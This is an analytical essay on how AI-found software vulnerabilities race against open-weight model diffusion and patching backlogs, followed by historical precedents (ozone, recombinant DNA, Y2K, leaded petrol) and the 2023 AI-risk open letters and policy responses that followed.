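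Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model, and they use it to find a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of products contain. This example assumes that finding the flaw takes a month, and that checking it and reporting it to the library's maintainers takes another. The remaining intervals come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of two weeks to patch. By convention, it says, the details are published around 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

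| Months after defenders get the model | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defenders find the flaw |
| 2 | A reviewer confirms it and tells the maintainers |
| 2½ | The maintainers publish a patch |
| 3 | An open-weight model reaches the same general ability (Raschka's 93 days) |
| 4 | The usual allowance for installing the patch ends |
| 4 to 7 | An open-weight model reaches the same hacking ability (AISI's July estimate) |

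If hacking ability spreads at the pace AISI measured, defenders finish either just in time or three months early. If it spreads as fast as general ability, attackers have a comparable model a month before the allowance ends. With a lag of 64 days, like Kimi's at release, attackers would have one before the patch exists.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the maintainers release a patch. The software industry normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If they take all 90 days, the patch appears in month five and the time allowed for installing it ends in the middle of month seven. The defenders then lose on every estimate except the top of AISI's range. Early access helps the defenders. Some Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and Raschka counts only from a closed model's public release.

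Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because anyone can see what has changed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines this "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap in six recent releases of Firefox. Defenders had already found these vulnerabilities, so an attacker could presumably use a weaker model than finding them would require. The period from two and a half to four months into the timeline may therefore be the most dangerous for anyone who updates slowly.

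### What defenders fixed

Finding flaws proved to be the easy part of software defence. Within about a month, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in important software. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches in one release. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes increases of over 1,000% in the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software.

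Fixing them was much harder, at least in open-source software, where the maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, two days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

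Given these figures, the average of two weeks per patch looks optimistic. It counts only flaws that have been patched, and when Anthropic calculated it in May, only the quickest maintainers had finished. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. They were also dealing with many worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

Reviewers were short of time as well. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list and confirmed 94% of those they checked. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers, mainly for lack of capacity. Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without this check, so some of the 4,460 may be false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it counts a patch as soon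 as maintainers release it, whether or not users install it.

The severity ratings are another weakness in the numbers. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found this gap in Anthropic's own records, and also found that the dashboard showed 421 patches while the detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with prioritising vulnerabilities, but anyone could check the comparison. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is considerably less dangerous than the headline counts suggest. But they may be underrating flaws that an attacker could combine, as Mythos Preview did with several in Linux.

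It is hard to say how much of this repair work would have happened anyway. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos Preview, as Axios noted in June, and OpenAI had its own defensive programme, Daybreak. Still, Glasswing made a specific request to named organisations and paid for much of the computing, and Mozilla's jump from one version of Firefox to another is hard to explain without the model.

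British ministers wrote to businesses about AI-assisted attacks in April, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defences. In the United States, the government ordered a suspension of access to Mythos 5 in June, and a federal testing centre later published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. These government measures gave defenders information or more time, but organisations still had to install the updates.

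### Proving that code is safe

Patching removes flaws one at a time, but a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced on 22 October is meant to rule out whole classes of them. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found along the way. A formal proof covers every input that its statement describes, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that are tried. A computer can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

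Such proofs used to take so much work that developers reserved them for exceptional software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI makes such proofs routine, defenders gain an advantage that even an attacker with a better model can't undo, because the flaws ruled out by a proof aren't there to find.

The guarantees are limited. In one case, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or other programs. Many of the published vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, but others let people bypass a login check, which can happen without a memory error. A proof also protects only products that include the proved version of the library, so a factory controller running the 2015 version is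 no safer than before.

### The cost of hurrying

A patch can break working software, so careful organisations test updates before installing them widely. Anthropic advises them to shorten these tests, which gives attackers less time but raises the chance of installing a faulty update. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed how much disruption one such mistake can cause.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The timing made people suspect AI. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said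 that AI did not cause its outage.

The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials did not give that explanation for the week's other disruptions, and the grounded flights in particular are not evidence for it. The one confirmed case is still significant, because the NSA has far more security expertise than most organisations that have to install the same updates. A regional water company might also break something while patching, and take much longer to find the fault.

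Organisations still should not delay patches, because engineers can usually end an outage caused by an update by reversing it, but they cannot undo the theft of medical records. In a hospital or an air traffic system, though, a few hours of failure can also be dangerous, so these organisations need a way to operate without their computers during updates.

### Fast and slow defenders

The evidence that AI favours defenders who act first comes mainly from organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it. Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Defenders can also find and fix flaws before they release code, so that attackers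 never see them. As old flaws are fixed and fewer new ones are introduced, even a very capable attacker should find less to exploit.

The opposing view is that overall safety depends on the slowest organisations. Attackers can choose their targets, and a company that patches its own products within days may still depend on a library whose two maintainers are months behind. Its customers may also not install the update. The November figures support this view for open-source software, and they probably understate the problem because they don't cover what happens after a patch is released.

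How much it matters that some organisations are slow to update their software depends on the harm. A criminal who wants a ransom can attack any clinic that has not updated, so the slowest organisations determine how many victims there are. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would need to disable something on which millions of people depend. Fewer organisations run such systems, and Anthropic deliberately gave many of them early access. A worst-case attack is therefore harder than one would expect from the backlog alone. But Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in its first two months, and Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. In October it opened its most capable models to more security professionals, through three levels of access.

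The commentary site Lawfare argued in July that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on improving security everywhere. The arrival of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within months supports the prediction. The restriction was still useful, because Mozilla and others used those months to repair software that attackers would otherwise have searched with the same tools. This helped organisations that could act within that time, but slower ones will still be making repairs when the next frontier model arrives and the time to prepare is again limited.

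## Ozone, gene splicing and the year 2000 bug as precedents

Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders a few extra months. People who think society can manage larger corrections often cite three twentieth-century examples. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and programmers repaired much of the world's software before the year 2000. The evidence that these efforts prevented a disaster is much stronger for ozone than for the other two.

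### Ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would destroy it. They based this prediction on chemistry, since nobody had yet observed any loss. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a vice-president of the company told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). In 1975 DuPont nevertheless promised to stop production if CFCs proved to threaten health.

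The warning had some effect long before anyone saw an ozone hole. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, then their largest use, and some other countries took milder steps. World production stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, according to a position statement by DuPont. But refrigerators and air conditioners still depended on CFCs. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that these uses were dangerous too, but the incoming Reagan administration did not act. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group, sued. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement obliged the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986. American companies now faced possible rules that bound only them, which made a treaty more attractive.

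In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. The following year DuPont backed worldwide limits on CFC production. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that in September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998.

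DuPont still opposed going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. An international panel of scientists then published its findings on ozone loss, and about three weeks after Heckert's statement DuPont announced that it would completely phase out the most damaging CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont later described the decision as voluntary and led by the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasized profit more. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would create a market for newer chemicals that DuPont was well placed to sell.

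Both explanations fit part of the record. The timing of the 1988 reversal suggests that the panel mattered, but DuPont had already accepted limits two years earlier. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But in 1988 companies still said that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, which means that governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone could fully replace them.

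Companies also overestimated how hard the change would be. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). In October 1991, after scientists found that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own end date.

Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union produced CFCs and resisted controls, while many developing countries wanted to keep the option of using them (Jehn, 2026). The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries more time. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid for their switch to alternatives. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) considers the fund the most important of these measures. That is plausible for China and India, which were industrialising and had little reason to pay for a problem that richer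 countries had caused.

The World Meteorological Organization reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. In 2026 unusual weather produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reported that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

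The treaty has needed correcting. Many of the substitutes, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so countries agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. Negotiators had also exempted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material, because they assumed only 0.5% would leak. About 3.6% now leaks, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to a study by Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

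### Recombinant DNA

The biologists acted before gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, had harmed anyone. The technique joins genes from different organisms. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg feared that laboratory bacteria with new genes might escape and cause disease, including cancer. In July 1974 it published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses into them.

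In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and ended the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months. The people observing it had known what had to happen before it could end. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes the common mistake of crediting the conference with calling for the moratorium. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists would still not do a few of the most dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

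From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages. Experiments had shown that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and none of the feared diseases had appeared. Commercial interest had also grown. In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria, and other firms wanted to follow. Whatever the motives, this was close to what Collingridge recommended, because the biologists had chosen strict rules that were easy to loosen as they learned more.

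*The Singularity Controversy* also calls the measures effective and says that everyone observed the moratorium. Compliance does seem to have been good, though in 1977 a team in San Francisco broke the later guidelines by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. But no trouble followed when the NIH relaxed the precautions, which suggests that they had not been preventing an epidemic. The experiments were probably much safer than the committee feared, so the episode is better evidence that researchers can stop than that stopping prevented harm. The scientists could not have known in 1974 how safe the experiments were, and a short pause was still a sensible way to find out.

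### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. A computer might therefore read 2000 as 1900, and then miscalculate interest, reject a payment or shut down. Unlike the chemists and biologists, the programmers who warned of this could say exactly which day it would happen. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, including $100 billion in the United States, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*. Britain spent an estimated £20 billion.

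When the year 2000 began, little went wrong. A New York man received a $91,000 late fee for a rented video, and some satellites stopped working for hours. Many people concluded that consultants and programmers had exaggerated the danger to make money.

This conclusion overlooks the preparedness paradox, in which preparation prevents the harm and so makes the warning look mistaken. The same happens with treaties, because "the disasters they prevent never become news", as Zaelke and Osho (2026) write of the Montreal Protocol in *Climate action whose time is here*. But bad forecasters can also use the paradox as an excuse, claiming that preparation prevented a disaster that was never coming. An uneventful New Year's Day is equally consistent with successful preparation and a false alarm, so deciding between them requires evidence about what happens without preparation.

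Italy, Russia, South Korea and Paraguay had reportedly done little about the year 2000 bug, yet they entered 2000 about as smoothly as the United States. This surprised the experts. Governments had advised travellers to avoid Italy and Russia and had withdrawn non-essential embassy staff. In the news report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international year 2000 group, admitted soon afterwards that the question of why the bug had not done more damage was "plaguing all of us".

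Defenders of the spending have two good replies, though neither explains everything. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that Russia and many poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things failed. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* said that software suppliers distributed their corrections worldwide, so people who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did. For example, customers elsewhere could have paid for the repair to an American accounting program that an Italian office used. But Italy was a rich country with plenty of computers, and a supplier's patch would not fix a program that an Italian bank had written for itself.

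The economist John Quiggin found further evidence in the events of 1999. Computers were already calculating with dates after 2000, and the consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before the deadline. Yet the year passed without serious incidents, even for schools, businesses and countries that had done almost nothing to prepare. Quiggin's *Y2K* concludes that "fix on failure", repairing problems as they appeared, was usually the best policy.

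The bug was nonetheless real. Audits of 100,000 British personal computers in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the date change. Computerworld quoted Frank Petersmark, a manager at the insurer Amerisure, as saying that the code his company examined would certainly have failed. Both are better evidence than the quiet January of 2000 because they come from examining unrepaired systems, although Petersmark had a budget to defend. The work probably prevented many failures in large organisations, but some of the money probably went on faults that people could have repaired later for less. Leaving repairs until something fails is acceptable for a video shop's systems but not for a hospital's emergency equipment.

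In 2026 some commentators again compared warnings about AI to the year 2000 bug. In September, Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, called the warnings a panic and suspected that someone had planned it, while conceding that there was no direct proof. Smith (2026) made the comparison in November in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. The year 2000 bug is a poor argument for ignoring a warning, because programmers spent years on repairs beforehand. By contrast, most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known patch.

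### What made these corrections possible

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A few large producers, and eventually every country | A small number of laboratories, many with public grants | Millions of computer owners, each able to act alone |
| Substitutes | Promising in 1987, ready some years later | Safer versions of the same experiments | Corrected software |
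| Visibility of harm | Only a theory until 1985, then a measured hole | Hypothetical throughout | Testers could reproduce it by moving a clock forward |
| Verification | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | Mostly trust, with grants at stake | Owners could test their own systems |
| Who paid | Producers and customers, with help for poorer countries | Researchers, through delay and stricter laboratories | Computer owners, who also gained |
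| Time | 13 years from warning to treaty | A pause of about seven months | A deadline known decades ahead |

No condition took the same form in all three cases. The year 2000 repairs involved far more people than the other two efforts, but needed no agreement because each owner who paid for repairs also benefited from them. The biologists had almost no way to check that others were complying, but they were few, knew one another, and were giving up only a few months of research. Ozone was the hardest case, because companies and countries could profit by continuing to make the damaging chemicals while others stopped.

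### AI on the same points

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and help with the costs. It argues that AI will be harder to govern because it moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

Requiring consensus is too strict. In 1987 scientists were still establishing what caused the Antarctic hole, and DuPont was disputing the need for deep cuts six months after governments had signed. Pielke concludes that uncertainty need not prevent effective action. Negotiators did, however, have a visible change that matched a theory published eleven years earlier. There is comparable evidence for AI cyberattacks, since testers can watch a model break into a simulated network. For loss of control there are only experiments and arguments, which is closer to what biologists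 had in 1974. Harm can also begin unnoticed. In 2026 MIT scientists found that ozone depletion had started decades before anyone discovered the hole (Chu, 2026, *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole*).

AI lacks a good substitute. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a model that cannot find software flaws is probably also a worse programmer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which cites the switch away from CFCs, proposes concentrating the most advanced research in one international body and banning it elsewhere. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection could continue, which would preserve some of AI's benefits, but companies could not sell them as replacements for a general-purpose model. A developer with unusually good safety methods might still gain from strict rules, as DuPont did,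 but its rivals would then accuse it of inventing the danger to sell those methods.

The number of actors depends on the stage. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule for them would resemble a rule for CFC producers. Once someone publishes a model's weights, though, the number of people who could misuse it is closer to the number of computer owners in 1999, and not all of these people have an interest in safety. The biologists' method fits neither group well because it relied on a small profession with a common funder, while AI companies answer to investors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI because the incentives to break non-binding agreements are too strong.

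That proposal is instead modelled on the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train frontier models, but they would have no equivalent of air sampling to find a copied model. Even air sampling has gaps. Scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and traced at least half of them to a single region. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says the emissions, mainly from factories in northeastern China, fell sharply after 2018. But emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, have been up to eight times higher than expected, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that members failed to agree in November 2026 on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

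Money may be the largest difference between ozone and AI. In 1988 the CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 is $695 million. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends a similar mix of incentives and penalties for cyber threats. Such a mix could work for modest tasks, such as helping poorer countries patch their software. Paying companies or countries to give up frontier AI would cost far more, given what developers are spending on data centres.

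Governments also have much less time to agree on AI than the 13 years they took to agree on CFCs. Managers preparing for AI have no known deadline like 1 January 2000. The seven-month pause of 1974 is the most encouraging of these precedents, but it ended quickly because the biologists knew what precautions they wanted. A pause in AI would need a similarly definite task.

### Corrections that came late

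People choose these precedents because they ended well. At Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, one person told Michigan Public (2025) that it had become "this mythical sort of event". A fair estimate of how often society corrects course in time would also have to count the failures, and nobody has a complete list of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on historical precedents, claims only that they show people can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work.

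Leaded petrol is a useful counterexample because some of the same people were involved. Thomas Midgley, who invented CFCs, had earlier developed the lead additive, and DuPont made both. In 1924, after workers had died making the additive, Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to persuade them it was safe. Doctors warned the public in the 1920s, and ethanol could have replaced the additive. Yet Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

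Having few producers and a workable substitute was therefore not enough to get lead out of petrol. Lead harmed people gradually, and they could not tell what had caused the harm. The companies selling it had no reason to prefer ethanol, which anyone could make. In the United States, the move to unleaded petrol sped up in the 1970s partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution rules. Carmakers then needed unleaded petrol, much as DuPont had come to need a market for its new chemicals. Both industries began to support replacing the old product after governments had passed or threatened rules that made it less profitable.

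## The open letters of 2023 and what followed

In 2023, when few governments had any rules for frontier models, AI researchers asked companies to pause. Biologists had made a similar request of one another in 1974. Three warnings from 2023 became well known: an open letter in March, a one-sentence statement in May and a policy paper in October.

### What each warning asked

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and governments were to impose it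 if companies did not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while officials worked on regulators, audits and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

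The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Veiga (2026) in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had backed the pause. The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. The statement did not call for action by anyone in particular, so executives could sign without having to change anything at their own companies.

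*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023, was much more demanding. *Science* published a revised version the following May as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors, who included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and leading Chinese computer scientists, wrote that humanity was "already behind schedule" in shifting effort from making AI powerful to making it safe. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development, and should require developers to give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. Since nobody knew how fast AI would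 advance, they wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when models reached specified capabilities, and to relax if progress slowed.

### What companies and governments did

No pause took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This fitted the letter's timetable, but OpenAI gave up nothing by waiting if it wasn't yet ready to train the model. Google was already training its Gemini models. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

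Politicians reacted more visibly. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the European Union's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and asked the American and European presidents to convene a global summit.

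The Senate hearing on 16 May was less closely connected to the letter, though one witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed it (Fortune, 2023). Altman, who agreed with parts of the letter according to CNN (2023), proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests before release and independent audits. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to stop this moving forward", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Congress has not created a new agency to license AI models.

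The extinction statement had the most prominent readers. It requested no particular policy, and they used it to support opposite ones. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She used it to argue for adopting the AI Act as soon as possible and for creating a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Six weeks later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He instead announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, and proposed an international expert panel at the summit he was about to host at Bletchley Park.

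UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in June that the developers' warnings had to be taken seriously. In July, Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI, UN News reported in *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’* (2023). Guterres told the council that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic risks, and in October he launched an advisory body.

| Response | Connection to the warnings | What happened later |
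|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Negotiators cited the pause letter | Became law in 2024 as part of the AI Act |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Sunak quoted the extinction statement when announcing it | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; still tests frontier models |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Sunak discussed it in the same speech | Further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi; the US and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration |
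| President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute | The order mentions none of the warnings | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June |
| UN advisory body | Guterres had cited the developers' warnings | Reported in 2024; the General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 |

Trump's revocation of Biden's order mattered more than the renaming of the two institutes, because it ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the federal government. The institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models. The British institute measured how quickly open-weight models were catching up at hacking, and the American one assessed GLM-5.3. Sunak's expert panel also survived and produces the *International AI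 Safety Report*.

The summits moved further from their original purpose. Bletchley was called a safety summit, Paris in 2025 an "action" summit, and New Delhi an "impact" summit. None of them produced a binding limit on training or releasing a model.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

Much of this work had begun before the warnings. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by December 2022 the EU's member governments had agreed that it should cover general-purpose AI. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the pause letter to press governments to apply ethical principles they had adopted in 2021.

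Some of the official interest in extinction also predated the extinction statement. On the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Britain had announced its £100 million taskforce on AI models in April. The institute that Sunak launched in November made this taskforce permanent, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

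ChatGPT and GPT-4, rather than the open letters, could explain what followed. Millions of people had tried them by early 2023, and the pause letter was itself a reaction to GPT-4. The twelve European lawmakers said they were rethinking the law because the public had suddenly gained access to powerful AI, and mentioned the letter after that.

Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of the danger, even though some experts thought it would never arise. He could not have made that argument without the developers' signatures. The warnings probably had more effect on what governments chose to work on, particularly testing frontier models for extreme risks, than on whether they worked on AI at all. Even for this limited effect, the evidence is mostly politicians' own explanations.

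The October paper's influence is harder to establish. It called for companies to commit to specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September. The proposal that a third of research budgets go to safety would be easy to check only if companies reported such spending and agreed on what counts as safety. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which resembles what the paper had proposed for auditors, but he gave recent events as the reason.

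The organisers' assessment after six months was mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists hearings, White House meetings, a stronger draft of the AI Act and polls showing public concern. Marcus wrote in the same release that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and that no new laws had passed. The letter failed to bring about a pause. But Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people reacted, and by that standard it did well.

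### The objections

Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. Four of them wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the letter's sensible proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In their view, talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and lets companies blame a machine for what the companies chose to build. The institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it might be wrong about how soon AI would rival people at almost any task, but the consequences would be profound if it was right.

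AI systems now do much that critics in 2023 considered hype, including working as agents for long periods. But Gebru and colleagues' insistence that builders be held responsible for the harm their systems cause is as relevant to capable systems as to poor ones.

Many critics also thought the warnings distracted people from present harms. Gebru and colleagues listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said hypothetical risks drew attention away from the enforcement needed immediately (quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Kapoor and Narayanan, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems,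 but thought the Future of Life Institute's letter had misdescribed them.

The organisers answered that people could work on both. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI with pandemics, which the public had largely ignored before Covid-19. Guterres addressed both concerns in his *opening remarks* on information integrity (Guterres, 2023), where he raised the existential warnings and then spent the rest of the speech on hatred and lies online. A few speeches can't show how attention shifted overall, but researchers have since tested this in experiments.

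The two sides also wanted some of the same laws, including ones that would require independent scrutiny and hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to disclose their training data, and six months later Marcus complained that no major company had committed to do so. The companies' resistance to disclosure seems to explain this better than competition between the two groups of critics.

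Another possible side effect was a faster race between countries to develop AI. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it and lets company executives decide which risks count. The claim about executives fits 2023 well, since Sunak and Guterres both gave special weight to what developers said. The claim about competition is plausible but hard to test, because governments already had commercial and military reasons to want powerful AI.

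### Enforcement and rivals

The pause letter also had practical weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell, another researcher the letter cited, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring the computing used in training, which was workable. Biden's order that October used such a threshold, set at 10^26 operations. Altman had told senators that the threshold would have to move as training methods became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents, but admitted this would be harder.

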